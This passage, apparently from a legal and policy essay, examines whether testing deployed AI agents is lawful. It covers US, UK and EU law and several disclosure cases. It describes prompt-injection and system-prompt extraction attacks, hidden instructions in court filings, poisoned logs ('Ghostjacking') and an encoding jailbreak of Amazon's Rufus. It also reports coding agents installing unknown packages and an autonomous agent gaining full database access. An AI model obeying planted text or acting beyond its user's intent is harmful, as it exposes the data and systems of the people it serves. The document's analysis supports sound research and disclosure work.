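Indirect injection raises a different problem, which Khanna describes in *Ignore Prior Instructions*, a 2026 article in a Cornell student policy journal. The attacker writes only where they are allowed to, and the agent acts with its own valid credentials. On a strict reading of *Van Buren*, nobody has accessed anything off limits. The provision on damage by transmission may fit better because it doesn't require access, but an English sentence may not count as a "program, information, code, or command". "Information"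 is a broad word, so this may be less of an obstacle than proving that the attacker intended damage.

A court could avoid Khanna's gap by treating the agent as the attacker's instrument. Someone who tricks a shop assistant into fetching a file from the back office can't easily claim that only the assistant entered it. Khanna would rather have Congress extend "exceeds authorized access" to cover cases where an attacker makes an authorized system act outside its user's aims. That change would also cover most of the tests researchers now use to demonstrate prompt injection, unless it included an exception for good-faith research.

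### The OpenEvidence lawsuits

For a while, it seemed a court might settle some of these legal questions. In 2025, OpenEvidence, which runs an AI service that answers medical questions, sued three competitors. Its first complaint alleged that Pathway Medical had used stolen credentials and dozens of prompt injection attacks to learn its trade secrets and build a copycat product. The claims included breach of contract and violations of the CFAA and copyright law. *Medical AI Firm Suit Says Prompt-Stealing Hacks Stole Secrets* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports that Pathway allegedly also posed as a medical provider in Florida to get past a restriction on non-medical users.

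The litigation produced no ruling on prompt injection. Doximity, another of the three competitors, bought Pathway, and in October 2025 OpenEvidence dropped the Pathway case to pursue the same allegations against Doximity. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports that the dismissal was without prejudice, so OpenEvidence could in principle sue again. A week later, OpenEvidence told a court it had settled with the third competitor, Veracity Health (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health*, 2025). The Doximity case lasted another year, until the two companies settled (Hughes, *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*, 2026).

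Researchers might not have learned much even from a ruling against Pathway. Using stolen credentials and a false identity is much easier to describe as unauthorized access than typing a question into a public chat window, and a company building a rival product is an unsympathetic defendant. The complaint still gives researchers a reason not to pose as doctors to get into a restricted service.

Doximity's alleged conduct is closer to ordinary research. According to *Prompt Injection Hacking*, a summary by the law firm Kilpatrick, it included asking the service which model it used and telling it to repeat its rules. Pen Test Partners got much the same information from Eurostar's chatbot. Kilpatrick writes that no court has definitively decided whether prompt injection is theft of trade secrets or lawful reverse engineering, but thinks existing legal authority favors calling it theft. That argument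 depends on the instructions being secret and valuable, which would be hard to show for routine instructions such as telling an agent to be polite.

A US judge has sanctioned someone for prompt injection, though not under the CFAA. *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (Bush and Gray, 2026) describes a Connecticut case in which a man representing himself hid instructions in his court filings, in white text on a white background, for any AI reading them to agree with him. On 6 August 2026, the judge found that this broke the rule requiring people to certify that they file in good faith. The case has little bearing on researchers who test an agent through a chat window, because they make no such certification.

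### Amazon v. Perplexity

The most important ruling so far came in Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, which makes a web browser called Comet. Comet runs on the user's own computer and includes an optional agent, the Assistant. When a user asks it to find something on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Amazon alleged that the Assistant entered customers' password-protected accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent. Amazon tried technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter, then sued in November 2025 under the CFAA and a similar California law.

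On 9 March 2026 the district court ordered Perplexity to keep its agents off Amazon while the case continued. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Judge Maxine Chesney relied on *Power Ventures*, an older case in which a company kept collecting data from Facebook accounts, with the account holders' permission, after Facebook told it to stop. By that case's reasoning, Amazon's customers couldn't give Perplexity permission that Amazon had refused.

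The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, threw out that order on 4 August. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), the court found that Perplexity itself did not communicate with Amazon's servers, because only the browser on the user's computer did. The court also found that Perplexity had not used the Assistant as a tool to get in, because the user was the one accessing Amazon, with the Assistant's help. The Assistant itself couldn't be the one accessing Amazon, since the Act applies to persons and the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

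The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favor. The Act defines the crime and the civil claim in the same words, so the rule helps defendants in private lawsuits too. The judges thought Amazon's theory, which could have exposed ordinary shoppers to criminal charges, strayed too far from the Act's purpose of preventing hacking.

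On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September. The lawsuit continues in the district court. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) stresses that the judges left much undecided, including whether Perplexity had authorization, whether Amazon had lost $5,000, and whether a developer with more control over its agent would itself be accessing the site.

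The ruling's emphasis on hacking and lenity is somewhat reassuring for researchers, because it makes it harder for a company to use the Act against behavior it merely dislikes. The ruling may also protect people who write testing tools. EFF, a digital rights group that filed a brief in the case, says it often advises developers who worry about liability for tools that other people use to reach websites. If a tool runs on the user's machine, the developer can now argue that the user is the one accessing the site. The law firm Wilson Sonsini advises developers to avoid direct connections between their own servers and the sites their tools visit, so a testing service that sends its prompts from the cloud would have a weaker argument.

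The ruling helps the researcher much less, because the researcher is the user. In comments added to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), law professor Eric Goldman asks where the decision leaves Perplexity's users and whether Amazon could bring claims against them. The court said only that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. It also distinguished *Power Ventures* without overruling it. If the furniture shop tells a researcher in writing to stay off its website, further testing becomes considerably riskier, even if the chat window is open to everyone else.

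Many researchers now test with their own agents, which may go further than their owners intended. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) wrote in July that no case had yet addressed criminal liability for autonomous hacking by AI agents. If an agent is treated as a tool, a court will look for a person to hold responsible, most likely whoever started it. That person can argue that they never intended the access, but the argument is weaker if they gave the agent a broad goal, no list of permitted targets and unrestricted internet access.

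### The Justice Department's policy

In May 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors to decline CFAA cases where the evidence shows that the defendant did, and meant to do, "good-faith security research" (*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, 2023). To qualify, a person must test solely to find or fix flaws, in a way designed to avoid harm, and use the results mainly to make such systems safer. Looking for flaws to extort the owner doesn't qualify, so an accusation of blackmail, like the one Pen Test Partners faced over Eurostar, could have legal consequences if a prosecutor believed it.

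The policy helps someone who runs a few careful tests on the furniture shop's agent, reads one record and reports the problem the same day. It helps less if they download ten thousand records to show how serious the problem is, because someone with good intentions can still run a test that wasn't designed to avoid harm.

The policy instructs prosecutors but doesn't change the statute. Albert and colleagues note that it "could change tomorrow", and the Justice Department can withdraw it without Congress. A researcher planning a test should read the current text of section 9-48.000 of the Justice Manual, the department's rulebook for prosecutors, because the wording may have changed since the 2022 announcement. The policy also doesn't bind state prosecutors, who enforce their own states' computer crime laws.

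The department's decision not to prosecute doesn't bind private plaintiffs either, because Congress gave them the right to sue and the department has no power to take it away. The furniture shop could sue a researcher even if every federal prosecutor thought the researcher was acting in good faith, unless the shop had published a safe harbor.

### Copyright law and section 1201

Copyright law may also apply to a researcher's work. Section 1201 of the US copyright law, part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to a copyrighted work. Software is a copyrighted work, so bypassing a program's access controls to study it can violate the section even if the researcher copies nothing. Every three years the Librarian of Congress grants temporary exemptions, on the advice of the Copyright Office.

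One exemption covers good-faith security research on a program that runs on a device the researcher has lawfully acquired, or on somebody else's computer if its owner or operator has authorized the work. A researcher can therefore use it to examine an agent installed on their own laptop, but not a hosted agent like the furniture shop's unless whoever operates the server agrees. The exemption gives no defense under the CFAA.

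It is unclear how often section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act applies to prompt injection. A company would have to show that the agent's safeguards control access to a copyrighted work, perhaps the system prompt or the underlying program. OpenEvidence included a claim under the Act in its complaint against Pathway, but dropped the case before a court ruled on the claim.

Researchers asked for a separate exemption to test generative AI systems for bias and other untrustworthy behavior, but the Librarian refused it in October 2024. The Copyright Office had concluded that the obstacles they described, such as suspended accounts, came mostly from companies' control over their own services and not from section 1201. This is probably right, because an exemption from copyright law can't make a company reopen an account. The refusal didn't make such testing illegal, but the exemption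 AI researchers still have was written for security flaws and may not cover someone studying whether the shop's agent offers different refunds to different customers.

The next round of exemptions has begun. According to *Policy Pulse*, the Copyright Office received 43 renewal petitions by the deadline of 24 August 2026. Four of them ask it to keep the security research exemption, and they came from the computer scientists Matt Blaze and Steven Bellovin; Michael A. Specter; the Software Freedom Conservancy; and MEMA. Supporters and opponents had until 28 September to comment, and renewed exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. Renewal would keep the existing exemption as it is, and adding AI testing would take a separate petition.

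### The llms.txt study

A study from August 2026 is a harder case under these rules than any chatbot test, because the researchers' code ran on other companies' machines. Some websites publish files called llms.txt and llms-full.txt to help AI agents read the site. These files may tell an agent to install a particular software package, which is a bundle of code that programmers download from a public registry. If nobody has registered the package's name, anyone can register it and choose what code the agent downloads.

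Schneier (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, reports that researchers at an Israeli startup scanned 6,214 live domains belonging to defense contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms. They found 8,265 of these files. In 120 of them, each on a different site, at least one package or domain name was unregistered. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* lists possible causes, including abandoned or renamed packages, copying errors, and documentation made up by an AI system.

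The researchers then registered a handful of the names and uploaded packages that contacted their server when run. A Fortune 500 company's machine ran one within an hour. A few dozen more responses followed, some from other Fortune 500 companies and some from startups. The packages also sent back the names of the programs that had started the installation, including Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes.

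Reading public files and registering an unclaimed name carry little legal risk, and registering the name also keeps criminals from taking it. Almost all the legal difficulty comes from what the packages did after installation.

The researchers can argue that they did not access anyone's computer because they never connected to one. The companies' agents went to the registry, downloaded the packages and ran them, and the court in the Perplexity case put considerable weight on who communicated with whom. But the researchers wrote the code that ran inside those companies' networks and sent information out, so they may have been using the packages as tools to gain access themselves. People who spread malicious software also wait for victims to install it, and a court would be reluctant to accept a definition of access that excused them.

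Whether the researchers had authorization is also arguable. They didn't steal a password, and unlike someone using prompt injection, they didn't plant an instruction. The websites' owners had written the instructions, and the companies had let their agents install software. But those companies presumably expected the vendor's software, not a stranger's. *Van Buren* doesn't help the researchers much, because the defendant had permission to use the database, while they had no permission to use a Fortune 500 company's machine for anything.

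The packages did obtain information, even if only a list of programs, and the Act doesn't require it to be sensitive. A damage claim would be harder to make. Uploading a package looks like transmitting a program, but no published account suggests that the packages altered data or disrupted a system, and the researchers apparently intended only to measure a problem.

Loss would depend on how the companies reacted. A security team that finds an unknown package contacting a server abroad has to assume it is malicious, and a large company could easily spend more than $5,000 finding out it was harmless. It is unsettled whether such costs count as loss when nothing broke, and the company would still have to prove a violation.

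If the Justice Department's policy applied, the researchers could point to the small amount of data they collected and the public value of the warning. A skeptical prosecutor might ask whether they needed to run code on strangers' machines, and whether they told the affected companies promptly. The second point is unclear from the published accounts.

They could have shown most of the technical problem on machines of their own.

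| | Package run by other companies' agents | Package run by the researchers' own agents |
|---|---|---|
| Access and authorization | Disputed, with no permission from the companies | The researchers own the computer and can authorize the test |
| Information obtained | Names of programs on other companies' machines | Only the researchers' own data |
| Damage | None apparent, but the researchers couldn't control every machine | Confined to a machine they can wipe |
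| Loss | Possible investigation costs | None to anyone else |
| What the test proves | Large companies' agents really do this | These agents will do this in this setup |

The last row is the argument for the live test. A company can dismiss a laboratory demonstration by saying its staff would never let an agent install an unknown package, but it can't easily say that once its own machine has installed one. The researchers might have got some of that evidence without collecting anything from anyone's machine, by uploading an empty package and watching the registry's download count. But automated copying services also download new packages, and a count doesn't show which company or agent downloaded the package. The researchers could also have asked a few companies to take part, but that would have been slower and would probably have attracted the more careful ones.

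Testing a hosted agent in one's own account still carries some risk. If a researcher builds a test shop on the furniture platform, the computers still belong to the platform vendor. If the researcher breaks the vendor's terms, the vendor may close the account or bring a contract claim. Under *Van Buren*, the breach alone is unlikely to violate the CFAA, because the vendor gave the researcher access to that account. Getting from the test shop into a real shop's orders is more likely to violate it, because the researcher wasn't given access to those orders. A researcher who finds that this is possible should stop at the first record, keep only what proves the flaw, and report it, since opening more records increases the legal risk and adds very little proof.

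## Legal protection for researchers outside the United States

A researcher in Britain or Germany who tests a company's AI agent without permission has to consider their own country's anti-hacking law, and possibly the law of the country where the agent runs. Both countries make unauthorized access a general offense and largely rely on prosecutors not to charge well-meaning researchers. Belgium, Portugal and Poland have written conditional exemptions for researchers into their laws.

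### Britain: an offense without a research defense

Section 1 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* makes it an offense to cause a computer to perform any function intending to access a program or data, knowing the access is unauthorized. The attempt doesn't have to succeed, and a good motive is no defense. Someone who asks the shop's agent for a stranger's order, knowing the shop wouldn't allow it, may have committed the offense even if the agent refuses.

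Prosecutors in England and Wales must also ask whether a case is in the public interest, which gives a careful researcher some protection. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* describes a researcher working with the police who told a senior officer about accessing a criminal's network. The officer said not to worry, because prosecutors would consider the public interest. Researchers and industry groups object that nobody can get professional insurance or instruct colleagues based on such an assurance. The police can also seize a researcher's laptop long before a prosecutor considers the public interest.

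The main argument against a defense is that criminals would use it too. In a House of Lords debate in March 2026, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), one speaker warned of a "perverse incentive" that would let people with malevolent intent escape. This objection is reasonable if the defense depends only on what the accused claims to have intended, but it is less persuasive if the defense requires a prompt report, because someone who stole customer data is unlikely to have told the company the same day.

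In August 2026 Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed a much smaller step, a government review of whether a defense to section 1 is "necessary or desirable". His amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, printed in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), would give the government 12 months from the bill's passage to carry out the review. It would have to cover what safeguards a defense needs and how other countries handle the problem. Ministers would then have to tell Parliament whether they intended to propose a defense, and when.

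Two earlier attempts at reform failed in 2024 and 2025, according to *Policy Pulse*. In February 2026, two members of the House of Commons proposed reviews much like Clement-Jones's but withdrew them after ministers gave assurances about the government's plans, according to *Campaign mentioned as CMA Amendments withdrawn at Committee Stage from CSR Bill* by the CyberUp Campaign, which advocates a legal defense.

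It is unclear what has happened to the August amendment. Clement-Jones tabled it for Grand Committee, where peers don't vote, so it couldn't have passed at that stage against the government's wishes. The Commons considered the Lords' changes to the bill on 24 November, and the bill was due back in the Lords on 7 December. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) gives those dates but doesn't mention the amendment, though it is about incident reporting and might have left it out anyway. Even if the amendment becomes law, it will only produce a review, and researchers will have no new protection in the meantime.

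The UK government has a separate plan to include a legal defense for security researchers in a National Security Bill. Sources briefed on the plan told The Record that the defense would cover only people prosecuted for scanning internet-facing systems, and would require them to stop as soon as they identified a vulnerability. They would also have to be British nationals accredited by the UK Cyber Security Council, and to run the tests personally. About 300 people hold that accreditation, or 0.4% of the country's cybersecurity workforce. The Home Office said it was still refining the proposal.

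This defense would offer almost no protection to someone testing the furniture shop's agent. Scanning can show that the shop has a chat server, but finding out whether the agent reveals addresses requires sending it messages, which probably doesn't count as scanning. A researcher who stopped at the first suspicious answer would also have trouble convincing the shop that the flaw was real.

### Germany: access, interception and tools

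The German Criminal Code divides hacking into three offenses. Section 202a covers getting access to data not meant for the person by overcoming its special protection against unauthorized access. Section 202b covers intercepting data, for example while it travels over a network. Section 202c covers preparing either offense, including by making or distributing passwords or programs designed for it.

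Section 202a is narrower than the British offense because it covers only specially protected data. If the retailer connected the order search without any permission check, a researcher could argue that there was no protection to overcome. But German courts have accepted weak protection. In January 2024 a court in Jülich fined a programmer €3,000 for using a password he had found in readable form inside a piece of retail software. The password opened a database with details of roughly 700,000 shoppers. The court rejected his argument that a password stored so badly protected nothing. It is unclear whether instructing a model to keep orders private would count as protection, but the retailer could also argue that its website login does.

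German prosecutors normally need a complaint from the victim to pursue a case under section 202a or 202b, unless they see a special public interest in acting. This makes the retailer's attitude unusually important. A retailer probably won't complain if it is grateful for the report, but it might if it regards the report as blackmail.

A 2024 draft from Germany's justice ministry would have exempted researchers who looked for a vulnerability in order to report it, but it lapsed after the governing coalition collapsed. On 25 August 2026 the Gesellschaft für Informatik, the country's association of computer scientists, and partners from industry and research published a white paper that called for reform again. According to *Policy Pulse*, they want to require prosecutors to prove a specific intent to cause harm, and to protect people who properly report a vulnerability to the manufacturer or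 another responsible body. They also want copyright, trade secret and data protection law changed to match.

According to the white paper, section 202c "already criminalizes" providing and using tools needed for sound security analysis. That is somewhat overstated, because the Constitutional Court decided in 2009 that the section doesn't cover a tool merely because criminals could misuse it. Still, a researcher who writes a program specifically to make shopping agents reveal orders would have to explain its purpose to a prosecutor. British industry groups told The Record that Germany's legal framework is less restrictive than Britain's. That may be true, but German researchers are evidently still uneasy about it.

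### Belgium, Portugal and Poland: exemptions with conditions

Belgium protects researchers under its law of 26 April 2024, which put the EU's NIS2 directive into effect. The law covers anyone, with or without a professional qualification, who acts without fraudulent intent or a wish to harm. The researcher must send a short notice within 24 hours of discovering a possible vulnerability and a full one within 72 hours, both to the organization responsible for the system and to the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium, the national authority. The researcher may do only what is necessary and proportionate to verify and report the vulnerability. Publication requires the Centre's consent but not the organization's, so a researcher who promised to publish after 45 days may be unable to do so without losing the legal protection.

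Portugal added an exemption for security researchers to its cybercrime law through a decree-law of December 2025. Researchers must be trying only to find vulnerabilities they didn't create and to improve security by disclosing them, and they may not seek financial gain beyond normal professional pay. They must immediately report what they find to the system's owner, the organization responsible for any personal data involved, and the national cybersecurity center. The decree-law bans some techniques outright, including phishing, social engineering and altering data. Researchers must keep any data they obtain confidential and delete it within ten days of the vulnerability being fixed.

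The Portuguese list of recipients suits deployed agents rather well. At the furniture shop, the platform vendor runs the system and the retailer decides how to use the customer records, so the rule would normally require a report to both. The drafters probably weren't thinking about AI agents, but they did not assume that one company is responsible for everything.

Poland has had a shorter exemption since 2017, in Article 269c of its Criminal Code. It protects people who act solely to secure a system, or to develop a way of securing one, and who promptly notify whoever controls it. The statute sets no deadline in hours and doesn't require researchers to report to a national authority or get consent before publishing. But their actions must not have harmed a public or private interest or caused damage. The exemption applies only to certain offenses, which include unauthorized access to a system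 but not obtaining information by getting around its protection.

### A test that crosses a border

Suppose the furniture shop and its servers are in Belgium, and the shop has no disclosure policy. A researcher in London opens an account and messages the agent to test whether it will reveal other people's orders. It reveals one stranger's name, address and what sofa they ordered. The researcher stops, saves a screenshot with the name covered, and sends a full report to the shop and the platform vendor that evening. A week later, the researcher learns about the Belgian Centre and writes to it.

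The table applies each exemption to these facts, moving the shop and its servers from Belgium to Portugal and Poland.

| Condition | Belgium | Portugal | Poland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Met | Met, if the researcher seeks no reward | Met |
| Telling the companies | Met | Met | Met |
| Telling the authority | Failed, because the notice was due within 24 hours | Failed, because a week isn't immediate | Not required |
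| Limits on access | Probably met | Probably met, if the researcher deletes the screenshot in time | Doubtful, because obtaining protected information is a separate offense |
| Avoiding harm | Probably met | Probably met | Disputed, because the stranger had an interest in privacy |
| Publishing | Needs the Centre's consent | Customer data must stay confidential | No consent required |

The researcher behaved well towards everyone involved but still loses the Belgian and Portuguese exemptions because they didn't contact an agency they hadn't heard of. Anyone planning a test should find the national authority's reporting address before sending the first message. Somebody who knows about a 24-hour limit can meet it, because the first notice can be brief.

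The London researcher could still be prosecuted in the United Kingdom even if they met every Belgian condition. The Computer Misuse Act covers people who act from within the United Kingdom even if the computer is abroad, and a Belgian exemption doesn't change British law. The researcher set out to get data they knew was off limits, so they have probably committed the section 1 offense and have to hope that prosecutors see no public interest in charging them. If they had asked only about their own order and the agent had disclosed a stranger's, they would have lacked the required intent.

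In Berlin the same researcher would have a better argument, because a prosecutor would also have to show that they overcame special protection against unauthorized access. German law treats an offense as committed where the person acted, so again the server's location doesn't help the researcher. They can ask Germany's national computer security team to pass the report to its Belgian counterpart, since NIS2 requires each EU country to name a team that coordinates disclosures. However, the directive doesn't grant researchers immunity.

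A researcher whose work falls under two countries' laws needs to be safe under both, so the less protective law determines the risk. The Record reports that some British firms already route sensitive research through countries with clearer rules. Moving staff to Brussels helps if the target is also in Belgium, but not if it is a server in Manchester, because the British Act also covers computers in the United Kingdom.

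### Data protection is a separate risk

Most of these exemptions concern hacking offenses, but a researcher who gets an agent to reveal another customer's order is also handling personal data. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the British version, retrieving or consulting that data counts as processing, as does keeping a screenshot, and the researcher needs a lawful reason to do so. The most likely reason is a "legitimate interest" in showing that the flaw exists, which has to outweigh the customer's interests. That argument is good for one record with the name covered but poor for a downloaded customer list.

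In Britain, section 170 of the Data Protection Act 2018 also makes it an offense to knowingly or recklessly obtain personal data without the consent of the organization that controls it. Unlike the Computer Misuse Act, this law includes a defense for conduct justified in the public interest. The London researcher may therefore have a defense to the data offense but not to the hacking offense, although both arise from the same message to the chatbot.

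Portugal exempts researchers from hacking charges only if they handle personal data lawfully. A researcher who keeps a customer's unredacted order for a conference talk could therefore lose that exemption as well as break data protection law. A safe harbor from the retailer can't remove this risk, because the retailer can't waive its customers' right to complain to a regulator.

Researchers can avoid much of the problem by using their own data. They can open two accounts at the shop, place a small order from one, and see whether the agent reveals it to the other. If it does, they have demonstrated the flaw without seeing anyone else's address. This is still unauthorized testing, but a prosecutor would find it much harder to show that anyone had been harmed.

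### When the agent does something unexpected

The two-account test works only if the agent returns the order the researcher asked for. It might return 50 strangers' orders, or misunderstand the request and cancel somebody's delivery. The drafters of these exemptions mostly had in mind systems whose responses a competent tester could predict, and some of the conditions work better than others when the system is an agent.

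Belgium's test of necessity and proportionality suits research on AI agents best, because it depends on what the researcher did. Someone who asked for one order, received 50, and closed the window can argue that they did no more than was needed. Someone who tested a refund tool on live accounts without considering what might go wrong would have a weaker case. Poland's condition depends more on the result. A single cancelled delivery could count as damage even if nobody could have foreseen it, so two researchers who sent the same message could be in different legal positions because the agent behaved differently.

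Verification is also harder. Language models sometimes invent plausible details, so a researcher who immediately reports the first stranger's address may be reporting one that isn't real. Repeating the attack to check may expose another real customer. A vendor that wants to know how reliable the attack is may ask for 20 attempts, which would reveal about four strangers' orders if the attack works one time in five. "Necessary to verify" should mean the fewest attempts that establish that the data is real. The vendor can measure the success rate on a copy of the system with invented customers.

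Portugal's list of banned techniques includes social engineering, which prompt injection often resembles, since the tester may pretend to be a manager or make up an emergency. The ban is presumably meant to protect people from deception, and a court should read it that way, but a cautious researcher might still avoid such prompts. Hiding text in a delivery note could arguably also breach the ban on altering data.

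If the researcher also tests with an agent, both sides of the exchange are unpredictable. A commentator quoted by Computer Weekly argued that the 1990 British Act was never designed to accommodate automated attacks of this kind. The government's planned defense may not accommodate them either. It would require accredited people to run tests personally, which leaves it unclear whether they could use an agent at all, according to The Record.

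A careful test of a deployed agent can fit within the Belgian exemption, and probably the Portuguese one, but the researcher can't be sure it will when they send the first message. A better statute would judge researchers by the risks they could reasonably have foreseen and by how quickly they stopped and reported once something went wrong. It could also require them to use their own accounts where possible, and to avoid tools that move money or send messages unless the deployer has agreed. These conditions would still deny protection to a thief, and a researcher could check before starting that they met most of them.

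## Whether to name the deployer

Suppose the researcher has tested the furniture shop's agent lawfully, reported that it reveals strangers' orders, and waited until the embargo ended. They can now publish, but must decide whether to name the shop. Finders' policies may not cover this decision. Zenity, for example, is open to including a vendor's comment when it publishes, even if the vendor denies the vulnerability, but its policy has no rule for companies that only run the vendor's agent.

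### Four things "naming" can mean

The researcher could name the platform but none of the shops that use it. This is usually right, for the same reason that ordinary advisories name the product. 404 Media's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws* describes how the hacker Jamieson O'Reilly showed that outsiders could get into someone's copy of Moltbot, a personal AI agent, and from there into their private messages. Readers needed the product's name, but not the names of other users, to check their own copies.

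Researchers who studied chatbot plugins for websites disguised the products' names, calling the most widely used one "P1". Intelligibberish's *Your Customer Service Chatbot Is a Security Hole* (2026) reports that P1's maker fixed the plugin's flaws and that another plugin now logs warnings about possible attacks, but the rest remained vulnerable on thousands of websites. A shop owner who reads the study can't tell whether their plugin is P1.

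The researcher could also name one shop. This makes most sense when the shop itself caused the problem, for instance by removing the platform's search limit. Naming only the platform would then alarm hundreds of shops that had left the limit in place.

Someone who scans many websites could publish a list of every shop that has made the same mistake, but that would show attackers as well as customers which shops are vulnerable. Or they could publish only the total, as in the llms.txt study, which left its Fortune 500 companies unnamed. A total shows how common a problem is without exposing anyone, but it is hard for outsiders to check.

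### Rein Security's unnamed retailer

Rein Security found a chain of vulnerabilities in a major retailer's AI shopping assistant on 12 March 2026, during independent testing. The chain could have let attackers bypass security controls. SecurityInfoWatch reported it on 21 July, 131 days later.

If the retailer had repaired the assistant by July, attackers would have gained little from knowing the retailer's name. If it hadn't, leaving out the name gave only partial protection. Few major retailers have AI shopping assistants, so an attacker could find this one by trying them all, which an ordinary customer is much less likely to do.

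Researchers at 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty program for AI, named Amazon when they reported a flaw in its shopping assistant, Rufus. The assistant would answer harmful requests, such as how to make illegal substances, if someone encoded them to get past its filters. This flaw threatened Amazon's shoppers less than a leak of their orders would have, so naming the company put few people at risk, but it also gave shoppers little information they could use.

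### CodeWall and McKinsey

CodeWall, a startup that sells automated attack testing, named the consulting firm McKinsey after testing Lilli, the AI platform McKinsey built for its staff. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, its agent found the main flaw on 28 February 2026, and CodeWall emailed McKinsey the next day. On 2 March McKinsey's security chief replied, and the firm closed the unprotected entry points. CodeWall published on 9 March, eight days after its first email.

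The agent found 22 entry points that didn't require a login, and one of them allowed SQL injection, so it didn't need prompt injection. CodeWall wrote that within two hours the agent could read and change the whole production database, which held 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files and 57,000 user accounts. Lilli's system prompts were in the same database, so an attacker could have changed the advice that consultants received.

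McKinsey told The Stack that it had fixed the vulnerability within hours. It said an investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, had found "no evidence that client data or client confidential information were accessed" by CodeWall or anyone else without authorization.

Kiledjian (2026), in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform. Here’s what holds up*, argues that CodeWall confused what its agent could have reached with what it retrieved. CodeWall published no screenshots or other proof, and its large figures may come partly from counting database rows. He therefore thinks both companies' statements could be true. McKinsey's statement also covers only client data, so it doesn't address CodeWall's claim that its agent had read individual employees' search histories.

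Published accounts leave some doubt about whether CodeWall had permission to test McKinsey's systems. CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that he had asked a model to find high-profile organizations with public disclosure guidelines, and that it selected McKinsey. He said that following McKinsey's policy "counts as explicit authorization to test within their guidelines". Digital Today, relaying The Register's report, wrote that the agent began accessing McKinsey's assets without permission.

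Digital Health Insights' *Autonomous agent hacks McKinsey’s AI platform in two hours* (2026) places the test within McKinsey's disclosure program on HackerOne, which invites researchers to test designated systems and lets them publish after a fix. But Kiledjian points out that neither CodeWall nor independent reporting had confirmed that Lilli's live database was one of those systems. If it wasn't, the policy didn't authorize the test, even though McKinsey responded politely afterwards.

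Other companies' policies show why scope matters. The *Responsible Disclosure Program Terms of Use* of BCG, a rival consulting firm, forbid access to any third party's data and exclude it from the safe harbor. A consulting firm's database probably contains a lot of client information, so a similar test at BCG could quickly lose its protection. The publisher McGraw Hill tells researchers to stop and report immediately if they come across personal information.

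Price also said that McKinsey's staff had proofread and amended CodeWall's post and agreed on the publication date. If so, McKinsey at least accepted that CodeWall would name it, which makes the case a poor precedent for naming a company that objects.

### Tenet Security and half of the Fortune 500

Tenet Security, another startup, presented an attack called Ghostjacking at the DEF CON hacking conference on 9 August 2026. It is a form of prompt injection in which the attacker plants instructions in a company's logs, where an AI agent later reads them. Tenet demonstrated the attack on agents connected to Cloudflare, which carries and filters web traffic, and to Datadog and Sentry, which monitor software for errors.

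Infosecurity Magazine's *Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* says Tenet found that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable. The only apparent basis for this is that 42% of them (210 companies) use Cloudflare and 48% (240) use Datadog. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* gives a similar share, but only for how many companies use each platform.

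A company that uses Datadog is vulnerable to Ghostjacking only if it has also connected an AI agent that reads the logs and can run commands or change settings, and the agent obeys the planted text. Tenet measured only some of these conditions. In its tests of the Cloudflare attack, Claude Code obeyed about nine times out of ten.

According to SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections*, Tenet also found at least 48 organizations with a potentially susceptible Cloudflare setup, including six confirmed Fortune 500 companies (1.2% of the list). The true number may be a good deal higher, because outsiders can't see most companies' agents, but finding at least six that may be exposed doesn't show that half are vulnerable.

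Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) gives a more direct count of 2,388 organizations exposed to an earlier attack, which used fake error reports in Sentry. In tests, Tenet saw more than 100 agents, including some at real organizations, act on planted errors. CPO Magazine reported successful tests at Fortune 500 companies. Tenet didn't name those companies, so nobody can ask them whether they had agreed to take part.

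Infosecurity Magazine said the organizations with the exposed Cloudflare setup included a trillion-dollar technology company, a payments provider and a leading AI research lab. Such descriptions make a finding sound more impressive but don't help customers much. Few technology companies are worth a trillion dollars, so the first description also casts suspicion on several innocent companies.

Still, Tenet was right not to publish the 48 names. It had told the three platforms in June, and said everything fixable had been fixed before its talk. But it also said the platforms acknowledged that they couldn't fix the underlying problem themselves, so each company had to restrict its own agent. A published list would have shown attackers where to try a method that no vendor's patch would fully stop.

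Tenet could have warned the 48 organizations privately, though. SC Media and Infosecurity Magazine describe its reports to the platforms but mention no messages to those organizations. Writing to 48 organizations is much easier than writing to 2,388, and Tenet could have done it a few days before the talk without explaining the whole attack.

### Testing the argument for naming

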